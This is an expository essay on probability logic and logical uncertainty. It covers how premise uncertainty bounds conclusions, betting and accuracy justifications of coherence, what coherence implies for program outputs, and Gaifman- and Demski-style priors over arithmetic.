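Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, state the general result that if a conclusion follows from some premises, its uncertainty can't exceed the sum of theirs. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, credits Ernest Adams with first recognising the importance of this result, and gives a proof that needs almost no algebra. Edgington joins the premises into one conjunction. The conclusion follows from this conjunction, so it is at least as probable, and we only need to know how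 uncertain the conjunction can be.

For two premises, the answer is Fréchet's lower bound. She pictures it as two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, which must overlap by at least 0.7 to fit lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. The uncertainty of the conjunction is therefore at most 0.3, the sum of the premises' uncertainties, 0.1 and 0.2. The same argument extends to further premises, added one at a time.

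With fifty premises at 0.99 each, the uncertainties add up to 0.5, so the conclusion is guaranteed a probability of only 0.5. Suppes proves that no better guarantee is possible in general. If each premise is false in its own separate 1% of cases, then some premise is false in half of all cases, and a conclusion that needs all fifty can be false in that entire half. With a hundred premises, the guaranteed probability falls to 0. *Degradation in Probability Logic* describes the same effect for several other forms of inference, where with enough uncertain premises the conclusion can have any probability from 0 to 1.

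The lottery paradox is an extreme case. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, "ticket 1 won't win" is almost certain, and so is the same statement about each other ticket. Together these statements imply that no ticket will win, which is false. Each statement has an uncertainty of one in a million, and these add up to 1, so the bound allows the conclusion to have probability 0.

The guarantee improves if we know more about the premises. If the fifty are independent of one another, their conjunction has probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. Redundant premises also help, because the conclusion can hold even if some of them are false. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on all 1,000 answers, so if each answer has probability 0.99 of being correct, the guaranteed minimum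 probability is zero. But "at least 600 are Democrats" fails only if at least 30 of the 629 answers are wrong. The expected number of wrong answers among them is at most 6.29, so the probability of 30 or more is at most 6.29/30, or about 0.21. The weaker conclusion is therefore at least 79% probable, even if the errors aren't independent.

The bound depends on the premises and not on the length of the deduction. A million-line deduction from two premises, each with probability 0.99, still guarantees its conclusion a probability of at least 0.98. Applying the modus ponens inequality at every line might give a weaker bound, because the uncertainty of a premise used ten times would be counted ten times. Joining the premises into a single conjunction first avoids this. In a proof from axioms, every premise has uncertainty 0, so the total is 0 and the conclusion must have probability one.

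Doty (2026), in *Suppes' Theorem For Probability Logic*, gives a computer-checked proof that a conclusion follows from its premises in propositional logic exactly when its uncertainty is at most the sum of theirs, whatever the probabilities. One direction is the bound above. For the other, suppose the conclusion doesn't follow. Then some row of the truth table makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Putting all the probability on that row gives the premises a total uncertainty of 0 and the conclusion an uncertainty of 1.

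A coherent assignment also rules out the usual doubt about a long published proof, which is that it may contain mistakes. It seems reasonable for a mathematician to be 99% sure of each of fifty steps, which would guarantee the theorem a probability of only 0.5. But checking a step is a finite calculation on symbols that PA can carry out, so if a step is correct, the statement that it's correct is itself a theorem and must have probability 1. The mathematician may still be unsure about empirical matters, such as whether the journal misprinted a line, but these can't lower the probability of the theorem.

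### Why a limit on the number of steps doesn't help

Requiring probability 1 only for theorems with short proofs, while keeping the other rules, still forces every theorem to have probability 1. Suppose the limit is a hundred lines and a theorem needs 101. It follows by modus ponens from two earlier lines, each with a proof of at most a hundred lines. Both of these have probability 1, so the theorem does too. The same reasoning then applies to theorems that need 102 lines, and so on. A limit of one line gives the same result, because it is just the rule that axioms have probability 1.

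Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, make the same point about obvious inferences. It would be irrational, they observe, for someone who understands "and" to think "it is sunny and windy" more probable than "it is sunny". So we might want a rule that requires people to respect every obvious entailment, by never giving the conclusion less probability than the premise, while leaving them free on the difficult ones. But suppose A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. Respecting each link gives

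P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ),

and therefore P(A₁) ≤ P(Aₙ), even if nobody could see directly that A₁ entails Aₙ. Many difficult results follow from a chain of easy steps, so the rule for obvious entailments covers difficult ones as well.

The argument also works backwards. If someone gives a theorem probability 0.9, then every proof of it contains at least one line with probability below 1. The first such line is either an axiom or a sentence ψ that the person doubts despite being certain of both φ and φ → ψ. A rule could permit a small loss of confidence at each step, say 0.001, but then confidence could fall from 1 to 0 over a thousand steps. Such a rule also violates the ordinary laws of probability, since it lets a sentence be more probable than its consequences.

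Elga and Rayo instead drop the assumption that one set of probabilities describes a person's whole state of mind. In one of their examples, a crossword solver can't think of a word ending in "MT" but would immediately agree that "dreamt" is one. They represent this person by several coherent assignments, each of which applies in different circumstances. On this account, a person can be sure of one step of a proof while attending to it and of another step later, without ever considering both together.

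### The betting argument

The rules still need a justification, and the oldest one comes from betting. Suppose a bookmaker sells a gambler a ticket on a theorem for 0.9. The bookmaker has to pay out 1 in every row that T allows, and so is certain to lose 0.1. Only a price of 1 avoids the loss. This is the simplest case of de Finetti's theorem, with one ticket and one possible payout.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that only the rows consistent with T matter. It excludes rows where the theorem is false, since T refutes them, but the bookmaker doesn't know that T refutes them. So the argument shows that a price below 1 loses money in every case consistent with T, but not that a bookmaker should be able to tell which cases those are.

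Hacking (2012) attacks the argument on this point in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a reprint of a 1967 paper. He takes up Leonard Savage's worry about a bet on a remote digit of π, and first observes that bets pay only when someone finds out the truth. If nobody ever proves the theorem, nobody can collect on the ticket, and the bookmaker keeps the 0.9.

Hacking also proposes a different test, by which a person is incoherent only if someone who knows no more than they do can be sure of winning money from them. Borel's coin, for example, has landed, but the bookmaker hasn't seen it. If it came up heads, a bookmaker who prices a bet on heads at 0.5 is certain, in one sense, to lose money to a buyer. But only a gambler who has seen the coin can be sure of this, and nobody would call the bookmaker irrational for losing to such a gambler. The ticket on the unproved theorem is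 similar, because a gambler who has the proof will buy it, while one without the proof can't be sure whether to buy or sell.

Hacking's test still rules out some prices. If a bookmaker prices a conjecture at 0.9 and its negation at 0.3, a gambler can sell the bookmaker tickets on both for 1.2 and pay out 1. The gambler needs to know only that exactly one of the two is true, which the bookmaker already knows. The earlier bookmaker's three prices became exploitable when someone proved B → A. By Hacking's test, that bookmaker was blameless until they learned of the proof, and became incoherent only if they kept the same prices afterwards.

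*How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics (2019)* raises a fair worry about what this reply leaves of the old distinction between coherent and incoherent prices. The distinction survives, but it now depends on the person, so the same three prices can be coherent for one bookmaker and incoherent for another who has read more mathematics. Judging a list of probabilities now requires knowing what its author had worked out at the time, as well as the list and the theory. Even that isn't always clear, since a gambler may start with exactly the bookmaker's information and then think for an hour longer.

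### The accuracy argument

Another justification doesn't involve money. The philosopher James Joyce introduced arguments of this kind in 1998. They treat a person's probabilities, or credences, as estimates of truth-values, and penalise them for being far from the truth. Under a squared-error score, the penalty for a credence p in a sentence is (1 − p)² if the sentence is true and p² if it's false.

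A theorem is true in every logically possible case, so a credence of 0.9 always has a squared error of 0.01, while a credence of 1 has none. A credence of 1 is therefore better in every case. For an undecidable sentence, neither credence is better in both cases. If the sentence is true, the squared error is 0.01 for a credence of 0.9 and 0 for a credence of 1, but if it is false, the errors are 0.81 and 1.

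The argument also applies to whole lists. The earlier incoherent list gave 0.8 to A, 0.7 to A → B and 0.4 to B. Moving each number by a thirtieth makes the list coherent and lowers its total penalty in every row.

| A | A → B | B | Cost of the original list | Cost of the repaired list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.49 | 0.487 |
| true | false | false | 0.69 | 0.687 |
| false | true | true | 1.09 | 1.02 |
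| false | true | false | 0.89 | 0.887 |

For every incoherent list, some coherent list has a lower penalty in every row, but no such list exists for a coherent one. The geometry is the same as for the bets. If a point lies outside the solid of coherent lists, the nearest point in the solid is closer to every corner than the original point is.

The accuracy argument avoids Hacking's point about payment, because a credence of 0.9 in a theorem is 0.1 away from the truth whether or not anyone ever finds the proof. But his other point still applies, because the accuracy argument also depends on which rows count. If a person hasn't ruled out a row in which the theorem is false, then for them a credence of 1 might be 1 away from the truth, so it no longer beats 0.9 in every row.

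Hacking's reply, applied to accuracy, leads to a norm called Personal Probabilism. A case is personally possible for someone if they haven't ruled it out by observation, proof or other reasoning. Under the norm, their credences should be a weighted average of the truth-values in their personally possible cases. The mathematics is the same as before, but with a larger set of cases. Credences that violate the norm are open to a loss in every personally possible case, and some other set of credences is more accurate in all of those cases. Credences that satisfy the norm have neither fault. When the person proves something, they rule out cases, and the norm restricts their credences further. Someone who has proved a theorem has no cases left in which it's false, so they must give it probability 1.

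One objection is that this excuses ignorance too easily. A person who has never considered how "A or B" relates to A and to B has all eight rows open, and may think A more probable than "A or B". They don't violate the norm, but we can still ask whether they should have thought for longer. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in a sentence, and can pay 95 for a ticket worth 100 if the sentence is true. Without checking, they expect the ticket to be worth 90, so they decline. If they check first, they expect a 90% chance of finding that the sentence is true and making a profit of 5, which is worth 4.5 on average. Checking is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 4.5. An easy tautology takes almost no effort to check, so there's rarely an excuse for being unsure of one.

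A person who follows the standard rules can't reason in this way, as Elga and Rayo show with a story about John Watson. Professor Moriarty threatens to explode a bomb unless Watson solves a difficult logic puzzle by noon. With seconds left, Watson can read the answer on a note with a tiny effort. He should obviously be allowed to read it. But the standard theory makes him certain of the solution from the start, so according to the theory, reading the note would only waste effort. The theory is therefore wrong about what he should do, even though no other credence in the solution would be more accurate.

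### Certainty as an ideal

Defenders of the standard rules can accept all this and still hold that certainty about theorems is the right standard. Isaac Levi distinguished what a person is committed to from what they manage to do. Someone who orders forty items at listed prices owes the total, even if they haven't added it up. Similarly, someone who fully accepts the axioms of PA is committed to all their consequences. They ought to meet that commitment as far as they can, with training, pencil and paper, or a computer, but no one blames them for falling short. Elga and Rayo cite Declan Smithies for a similar distinction between ordinary standards of rationality, which don't require logical omniscience, and ideal standards, which do. David Christensen has also defended coherence as an ideal that people can fall short of without being at fault.

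This defence relies heavily on induction along a proof. If a person accepts the axioms but is still unsure of a theorem, then somewhere in the proof they are certain of φ and of φ → ψ but not of ψ. That looks like a mistake by anyone's standard, and we can see that such a line must exist without producing the whole proof.

But this assumes that the person has a credence in every line. Real people have never considered most of the lines in an undiscovered proof, and it's odd to accuse them of mishandling sentences they have no opinion about. The induction proves a result about complete assignments, which cover the whole language. If a person has only a few hundred opinions, it shows only that those opinions can't be extended to a complete coherent assignment, and the person may have no way of knowing that.

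In a 2004 paper, Gaifman objected to the ideal itself. He saw no reason to treat limited deductive ability as a defect of rationality when we don't treat ignorance of physics as one. Both leave a person unsure of things that are true, and both take work to overcome. An ideally informed person would also know all of physics, but no one proposes that the rules of probability should require certainty about physics.

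Smithies holds that rationality demands omniscience about logic but not about empirical matters. The natural reason is that a theorem follows from what a person already accepts, whereas facts about physics require new observations. This distinction is fair if "follows" means that a proof exists, but it is much less convincing as a claim about what a person can find out in practice. Factoring a 300-digit number could take a large computer years, while measuring the boiling point of a liquid takes a thermometer and a few minutes.

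The effort that reasoning takes suggests a narrower version of the ideal, which applies only to a reasoner who can make any number of deductions instantly and effortlessly. Such a reasoner would have no excuse for leaving a theorem uncertain, but would still need a thermometer to learn the temperature. This difference justifies treating theorems differently from empirical facts and giving every theorem probability 1. By the same reasoning, someone who has to work through each step should prove a theorem only when the answer is worth the effort.

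## What coherence says about the output of a program

Running a program is one way to prove a theorem. If a program halts and outputs 8, then PA proves that it outputs 8, so a coherent assignment must give that statement probability 1. This is true even if the run would take longer than anyone could wait.

### Turning a run into a sentence

The language of arithmetic has no words for programs, so we need a way to express "program p outputs x" using only numbers, addition and multiplication. Take a small program that starts with the number 6. At each step it halves the current number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. When it reaches 1, it halts and outputs the number of steps it took. The current number goes through the values

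6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1,

so the program outputs 8.

This list is the program's execution trace, a record of its state at the start and after each step. A larger program's state includes everything in memory, but that is still a finite string of symbols, so a single number can encode it.

The quantifiers of arithmetic range over numbers, not lists, so the whole trace also needs a numerical code. Gödel's method uses remainders to encode any finite list as a pair of numbers. For example, the numbers 1095 and 10 encode the first three entries, 6, 3 and 10. The second number gives the divisors 1 + 10, 1 + 20 and 1 + 30, and dividing 1095 by 11, 21 and 31 leaves remainders of 6, 3 and 10. Remainders are easy to express in arithmetic, since r is the remainder of a divided by d when r is less than d and a = d × q + r for some q.

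"Program p outputs x" then becomes a sentence which states that there exist two numbers encoding a list with these properties:

- The first entry is p's starting state.
- Each later entry follows from the one before it by p's rules.
- The last entry is a state in which p has halted with output x.

For the small program, the rule that takes a to b is "a = b + b, or a is odd and b = 3 × a + 1".

### Why a true output is always provable

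If p outputs x, then a pair of numbers that encodes its trace exists, and we can prove the sentence by writing the pair down and checking it. For the small program, the main part of the check is eight equations, starting with 6 = 3 + 3, 10 = 3 × 3 + 1 and 10 = 5 + 5. The axioms for addition, n + 0 = n and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1, are enough to work out any particular sum. For example, 3 + 2 = (3 + 1) + 1 = 4 + 1 = 5. Multiplication reduces to repeated addition in the same way. Once we have checked the pair, "there exist two such numbers" follows by logic. In this sense, an execution trace is a proof of the program's output, as Garrabrant and colleagues describe it in *Inductive Coherence*.

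The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the general result behind this. If a program can always decide whether numbers stand in some relation, then arithmetic has a formula for that relation, and PA proves every true instance of the formula and refutes every false one. One such relation holds between two numbers when they encode a trace of p that ends in output x.

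PA also proves that p has at most one output. Two traces that agree at one step must agree at the next, so by induction two traces with the same start never differ. If p outputs 8, then PA refutes "p outputs 9", which must therefore have probability 0.

A proof that follows the trace is at least as long as the run, but PA sometimes has a much shorter one. Suppose a program adds up the numbers from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰ one at a time. No computer could finish the run. But PA can prove by induction that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, which gives the output in a few lines. For most long-running programs, nobody knows such a shortcut. A coherent assignment gives the true output probability 1 whether or not a short proof exists.

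### A program that is too expensive to run

A program that computes the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π would eventually halt, although nobody has the resources to run it for that long. Ten sentences describe its possible outputs, from "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9". One of them is a theorem and the other nine are refutable, so a coherent assignment gives probability 1 to the theorem and 0 to the rest.

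Giving each of the ten sentences probability 0.1 is incoherent, even though the probabilities add up to 1 and most people would choose them. *Logical Induction* uses the 87,653rd digit as an example. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. The paper traces recognition of this problem to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

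In 1967 Savage, who helped found the modern theory of personal probability, complained that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit. Seidenfeld and colleagues quote him as saying this would be "wasteful if the cost of computation were more than the prize involved". Savage asked whether the theory could be changed to allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any such change would lead to a paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

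Someone who doesn't know a digit of π can also be unsure of their own probabilities for physical events. Seidenfeld and colleagues imagine a statistician who knows that π begins 3.14159 but doesn't know the next digit. Someone picks a point at random inside a circle, and she wants the probability that it falls inside a square whose corners lie on the circle. Her probability is the area of the square divided by the area of the circle, which is 2/π. The digits she knows are enough to work out that 2/π begins 0.6366 and that the next digit is 1 or 2, so she can't tell whether a bet on the square at a price of 0.63662 is favourable. A coherent reasoner would know that 2/π is slightly less than 0.63662 and that the bet is therefore unfavourable.

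People also make mistakes about results that they could check in principle. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a prime number. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it isn't prime, and in 1903 Frank Nelson Cole presented its factors:

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

A simple program could have shown that Mersenne was wrong to call 2⁶⁷ − 1 prime by dividing it by 3, 5, 7 and so on until it found a divisor. It would halt after about 97 million divisions. At one division a minute, day and night, Mersenne would have needed about 184 years to do this by hand, but a modern computer can do it in about a second. The coherent probability that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime was 0 in 1644, just as it is today. Although the two factors were hard to find, the proof is short, since anyone who has them can check them with one multiplication.

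### A program that provably never halts

PA can prove that certain programs run for ever. Consider a program that searches for two positive whole numbers m and n with m × m = 2 × n × n. No such pair exists, because the square root of 2 is irrational, and PA can prove this with the usual argument. "The program halts" is therefore refutable and has probability 0, as does every sentence of the form "the program outputs x".

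No execution trace could show that the program never halts. A trace of a trillion steps without a result proves only that the program doesn't halt within a trillion steps. The proof has to cover every pair of numbers at once, so it needs induction.

The theory determines which programs are in this group. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, so we know that a program searching for a counterexample will never halt. His proof uses methods well beyond PA, but many logicians suspect that PA can also prove the theorem. If it can, an assignment that is coherent with respect to PA must give "the search halts" probability 0. Otherwise, the assignment may give this false statement a positive probability.

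### A program that never halts although PA cannot prove it

One program generates every proof in PA, one after another, and halts if it finds a proof of a contradiction. PA is consistent, so the program never halts, but PA can't prove this because it can't prove its own consistency. PA can't prove that the program halts either, assuming that PA never proves that a program halts when it runs forever. "The program halts" is therefore undecidable in PA, and a coherent assignment may give it any probability from 0 to 1.

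Suppose it gives 0.5. For any particular number N, PA can follow the program for N steps and prove that it hasn't halted by then. "The program halts within N steps" must therefore have probability 0, whether N is a thousand or 10¹⁰⁰. By the splitting law,

P(halts) = P(halts within N steps) + P(halts, but only after N steps),

so the last term is 0.5 for every N. The assignment gives the program an even chance of halting, but no chance of halting by any time that anyone could name.

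This satisfies both coherence conditions, since each concerns only one or two sentences at a time. No finite set of the sentences "the program doesn't halt within N steps" contradicts "the program halts". The contradiction appears only when we take all of them together and assume that every number can be reached by counting up from 0. PA can't express that assumption. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, PA's axioms are also true in non-standard models, which contain extra "infinite" numbers after all the ordinary ones. In some of these models, an infinite number encodes a "proof" of a contradiction, and the program halts after an infinite number of steps. The assignment puts half of its probability on such models. Gaifman and Snir's extra axiom about "there exists" sentences forbids this, and the next section covers the drawbacks of adopting it.

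Watching the program run never gives evidence against the 0.5 probability that it halts. Someone who thinks a program might halt normally becomes less confident as it keeps running, because they had put some probability on it halting earlier. Here, the sentence "the program halts within N steps" has probability 0 for every N, so learning that the program is still running after N steps leaves the probability that it halts at 0.5.

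Suppose a bookmaker sells a ticket for 0.5 that pays 1 if the program halts. The program never halts, so the buyer will collect nothing and the bookmaker is certain to gain 0.5. The price is still coherent for both of them by de Finetti's test, because PA doesn't rule out the row in which the program halts.

If a program halts, its execution trace proves that it halts, so a coherent reasoner must give that statement probability 1. The reasoner can therefore be unsure whether a program halts only if the program never halts. Anyone who could look up the probabilities in a coherent assignment and found 0.5 for "p halts" would know that p runs forever.

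### Doubting the axioms does not help

Someone who isn't certain that PA is true might argue that they needn't be certain of its theorems either, and so can give probability 0.1 to each possible digit. We can test this argument by letting T contain only the laws of logic, so that a coherent assignment can give the axioms of arithmetic any probability below 1.

Proofs that follow an execution trace need only Robinson arithmetic, a weak fragment of PA with seven axioms and no induction. The axioms state that 0 doesn't come directly after any number, that different numbers have different successors, that every number except 0 is a successor, and how to add and multiply. Robinson arithmetic can prove that x + y = y + x for any two particular numbers, but it can't prove the general statement that this holds for all numbers. It still proves every true sentence of the form "p outputs x".

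With only seven axioms, we can join them into a single sentence, R. Whenever p really outputs x, logic alone proves R → "p outputs x". A sentence can't be more probable than its consequences, so

P(p outputs x) ≥ P(R).

This bound applies to every true output of every program, however long the program takes. A person who gives R probability 0.99 must give the true digit at least 0.99. We can also choose the formula for "p outputs x" so that R rules out all other outputs. The nine wrong digits then have a total probability of at most 0.01.

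The same bound means that a person who gives the true digit probability 0.1 must give R at most 0.1, and so must be at least 90% sure that at least one of the seven axioms is false. Now suppose the person treats six remote digits like six rolls of a fair ten-sided die, so that every string of six digits has probability one in a million. One of these strings is the output of a program that prints all six digits, so R can have probability at most one in a million. If they treat strings of every length this way, R must have probability 0.

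Doubting the rest of PA doesn't change these results. Someone who is nearly certain of R must also be nearly certain of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, even if they reject induction. But doubting induction can matter for programs that never halt. Robinson arithmetic can't prove that m × m = 2 × n × n has no solution in positive numbers, because it doesn't rule out an extra number whose square equals twice its square. Someone who doubts induction can therefore coherently think that a solution might exist.

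### Deciding whether to run a program

Suppose someone offers a prize of 100 for naming a remote digit of π, and running a program to compute the digit costs 30. A person who gives each of the ten possible digits probability 0.1 expects to win 10 by guessing. If they run the program first, they are sure to win 100 and keep 70 after the cost. They should run it, and would still do better than guessing at any cost below 90.

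A coherent reasoner gains nothing from learning the result, because it already gives the correct digit probability 1. It can name the digit and expect the full 100, while running the program first would reduce this to 70.

The same is true of any program that halts. In general, the value of seeing an output is the expected payoff of choosing after seeing it, minus the expected payoff of the best choice available now. If one output has probability 1, the best choice is the same before and after seeing it, so the difference is 0. Coherence therefore can't help someone decide whether a calculation is worth the effort, but Hacking's weaker rules can.

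A coherent reasoner may still have a reason to run a program if it is unsure of something physical. *Logical Induction* describes a computer with a known program and an input wire. We might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss we haven't seen, or because we know the input but haven't worked out what the program does with it. Coherence allows the first kind of uncertainty. If the program prints one digit after heads and a different digit after tails, a coherent reasoner can give each digit probability 0.5 and run the program to learn how the coin landed. But it must already know which digit goes with heads.

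People often need to choose between calculations before doing them. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two programs that could process the same data set of size n. The running time of one grows roughly in proportion to n², and that of the other in proportion to n log n. The second must be faster once n is large enough, but either could be faster on a particular data set. Running both to find out would defeat the purpose, so a useful probability has to be an estimate made before either program has run. A coherent assignment can't contain such an estimate, because it already gives the correct answer probability one. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a coherent assignment represents what a reasoner might know after thinking forever.

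They wanted something that a real computer system could use earlier than that. They cite work on numerical methods that estimate the uncertainty in their own results, and on deciding which of many possible simulations are worth running. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein had already raised the problem in a 2015 technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. According to *New report*, MIRI's announcement of their paper, most practical reasoning involves some uncertainty of this kind, and building highly reliable artificial reasoners will require a better theory of it. Soares and Fallenstein introduce the problem with a box that contains a complicated machine. A ball goes in and comes out of one of two chutes, and someone who understands how the machine works may still be unable to work out which one. They later apply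 this point to an AI system that considers modifying itself. The system has the full text of the proposed new program, but it needs to predict what the program will do before running it. Modelling the system as a coherent reasoner would mean assuming that it already knew what the program would do.

### Planning for an output that does not occur

Before running a program, people often plan for each possible result. An engineer might decide to delay a launch if a simulation reports a fault and to go ahead if it doesn't. To compare plans, the engineer needs probabilities conditional on each result, such as the probability that the launch succeeds given that the simulation reports a fault.

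For a coherent reasoner, only one of these conditional probabilities is defined. If the simulation will not report a fault, then "it reports a fault" has probability 0, and conditioning on it with the formula P(A ∧ B)/P(A) gives 0/0. The reasoner can't say what it would expect after a fault report, or which plan would then be best.

Bets don't supply the missing number. Seidenfeld and colleagues describe a called-off bet, which is cancelled if its condition turns out to be false. Suppose a bookmaker buys s tickets on B at price c, on condition that A is true. The bookmaker gains

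s × a × (b − c),

where a is 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false, and b is the same for B. If A is a false statement about a program's output, a is 0 in every row, so the bet is always cancelled and nobody can gain or lose. By de Finetti's test, the bookmaker can set any price at all. They could even charge 0.99 for B and 0.99 for ¬B on the same condition.

An ordinary "if … then" sentence can't take the place of the conditional probability. Euclid proved that if 2ᵖ − 1 is prime, then 2ᵖ⁻¹ × (2ᵖ − 1) is a perfect number, one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. Mersenne could reasonably have concluded that if 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, then 2⁶⁶ × (2⁶⁷ − 1) is perfect. PA proves this sentence, so it has probability 1. But PA also refutes "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime", and a false statement implies everything. So "if 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, then 2⁶⁶ × (2⁶⁷ − 1) is not perfect" also has probability 1.

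## Building a coherent assignment for all of arithmetic

The examples so far involved at most a few dozen sentences at a time, but a coherent assignment for arithmetic has to cover every sentence of arithmetic. Infinitely many such assignments exist, although it isn't obvious that there are any. Gaifman's 1964 result describes them all but doesn't help choose between them, and no program can compute even one.

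### Weights on complete theories

For a finite list of sentences, a coherent assignment is a set of weights on the rows of a truth table. For the whole language, each row is infinitely long and assigns true or false to every sentence. The sentences a row marks true form a complete consistent extension of T if they include all the axioms of T and no contradiction follows from them. One complete consistent extension of PA is true arithmetic, the set of all sentences true of the natural numbers. Others contain false sentences that PA can't refute, such as "PA is inconsistent".

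Gaifman proved that the coherent assignments are exactly the probability distributions over complete consistent extensions of T. The probability of φ is the chance that an extension drawn from the distribution contains φ.

Every such distribution gives a coherent assignment. Theorems are in every extension, so they get probability 1. If T proves that φ and ψ exclude each other, no extension contains both, so the chance of drawing one that contains φ or ψ is the sum of the two separate chances.

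For the converse, we start with a coherent assignment P and list all the sentences of the language as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. We can arrange them in a tree, as Nilsson did for finite lists. The tree first splits into branches for φ₁ and ¬φ₁. The branch for φ₁ then splits into φ₁ ∧ φ₂ and φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂, and the splitting continues forever. By the splitting law, the probabilities of the two branches from each split add up to the probability of the branch they came from.

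We can therefore walk down the tree at random, choosing each branch in proportion to its probability. For example, if P(φ₁) = 0.8 and P(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) = 0.6, we make φ₁ true with probability 0.8, and if we do, we then make φ₂ true with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Every branch that T refutes has probability 0, so the walk never enters one, and each finite part of the walk is consistent with T. The whole walk is then consistent with T too, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many sentences.

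So an endless walk produces a complete consistent extension of T. The chance that the walk makes φ₂ true is P(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) + P(¬φ₁ ∧ φ₂), which equals P(φ₂), and the same calculation works for every later sentence. A standard theorem of measure theory shows that the branch probabilities define one distribution over endless walks.

As before, we can choose probabilities only for undecidable sentences. If φ is undecidable, some extensions contain φ and others contain ¬φ. Putting weight 0.3 on an extension with φ and 0.7 on one with ¬φ gives φ probability 0.3, and changing the weights gives any other value between 0 and 1. With PA, the tree never stops branching, because Gödel's theorem still applies after we add any finite number of undecidable sentences as axioms.

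A simple way to make all the choices is to go down the list and toss a fair coin whenever PA and the earlier choices leave a sentence open. The result is coherent, but it depends on the order of the list. Let B be "PA is consistent" and A be "PA together with B is consistent", so that A implies B, and suppose they are the first two sentences on the list. If A comes first, it gets probability 0.5. B is true if A is, and otherwise gets its own toss, so P(B) = 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. If B comes first, P(B) = 0.5 and P(A) = 0.25. The order of the list is a poor reason to prefer either assignment.

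### Drawing a theory at random

In *Logical Prior Probability*, Demski (2012) replaced the fixed order with random draws that favour simple sentences. A random grammar produces sentences one at a time by choosing each symbol with some fixed probability, so short sentences come up more often. The process keeps each new sentence unless it contradicts the ones already kept. The probability of φ is the chance that the process ever keeps φ. Demski hoped this would help formalise how people reason about conjectures.

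A later version draws programs instead of sentences. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, an online post, credits it to Fallenstein, Demski and the post's own author. As Garrabrant and colleagues describe it, the procedure is:

1. Start with the axioms of T.
2. Toss a fair coin to produce a string of bits, and run the string as a program. A particular program of k bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a thousand for 10 bits and one in a million for 20.
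3. Read the program's output as a list of sentences. The list may be infinite.
4. If the whole list is consistent with everything accepted so far, accept all of it. Otherwise discard all of it.
5. Return to step 2 with new coin tosses, and continue for ever.

The probability of φ is the chance that φ ends up among the accepted sentences.

A toy version shows how the probabilities arise. Suppose A and B are undecidable, but T proves that they aren't both true. Suppose only four programs exist, and each prints one sentence. Each draw picks the program for A with probability 1/2, the one for ¬A with probability 1/4, and those for B and ¬B with probability 1/8 each. The outcome depends on which program comes up first.

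| First sentence | Chance | What can follow | A true | B true | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | B is now ruled out | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| ¬A | 1/4 | B and ¬B are equally likely to come next | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| B | 1/8 | A is now ruled out | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| ¬B | 1/8 | A is twice as likely as ¬A to come next | 1/12 | 0 | 1/24 |
| Total | 1 | | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

A comes up twice as often as ¬A, but its probability is 7/12 rather than 2/3, because B can also be accepted first, which excludes A.

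The full procedure is coherent for a similar reason. For any sentence φ, some program prints only φ and another prints only ¬φ. With probability 1, the process draws both programs again and again. At least one of the two sentences is always consistent with what the process has accepted, so it eventually accepts one of them. Because it also never accepts a contradiction, the accepted sentences form a complete consistent extension of T, and by Gaifman's result the probabilities are coherent.

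Every sentence that T doesn't refute also gets a positive probability. If a program of k bits prints only φ, it might be the first program drawn, so P(φ) is at least 2⁻ᵏ. An undecidable sentence and its negation both get positive probability, so each has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. *Logical Induction* connects this property with Cromwell's law, the statistician Dennis Lindley's name for the advice to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 except for logical truths and falsehoods. A reasoner who updates by Bayes' theorem can never move away from either value.

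The process draws programs because some theories have infinitely many axioms. The induction principle of PA is a separate axiom for each property that the language can express, and no single consistent sentence of arithmetic implies all the axioms of PA. But a short program can print them all, so PA as a whole gets a positive probability even if the process starts from the laws of logic alone. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* gives this as the standard example of what the newer version makes possible.

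Nobody can carry out step 4, because checking that a list is consistent means knowing that a search for contradictions will never succeed. Demski's answer was to search longer each round, which produces estimates that converge to the right probabilities. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a later variant by Sam Eisenstat that looks only for contradictions between sentences in propositional logic, a check that a program can finish.

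### The case for the Gaifman condition

Demski's construction gives "PA is inconsistent" a positive probability, although PA refutes every particular candidate for a proof of a contradiction. Gaifman and Snir's extra axiom about "there exists" sentences excludes such assignments. Its equivalent for "for all" sentences has become known as the Gaifman condition:

P(∀x φ(x)) = lim P(φ(0) ∧ φ(1) ∧ … ∧ φ(n)) as n grows.

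In any coherent assignment, the left side is at most the right side, because a generalisation implies all its instances. The condition further requires the two sides to be equal.

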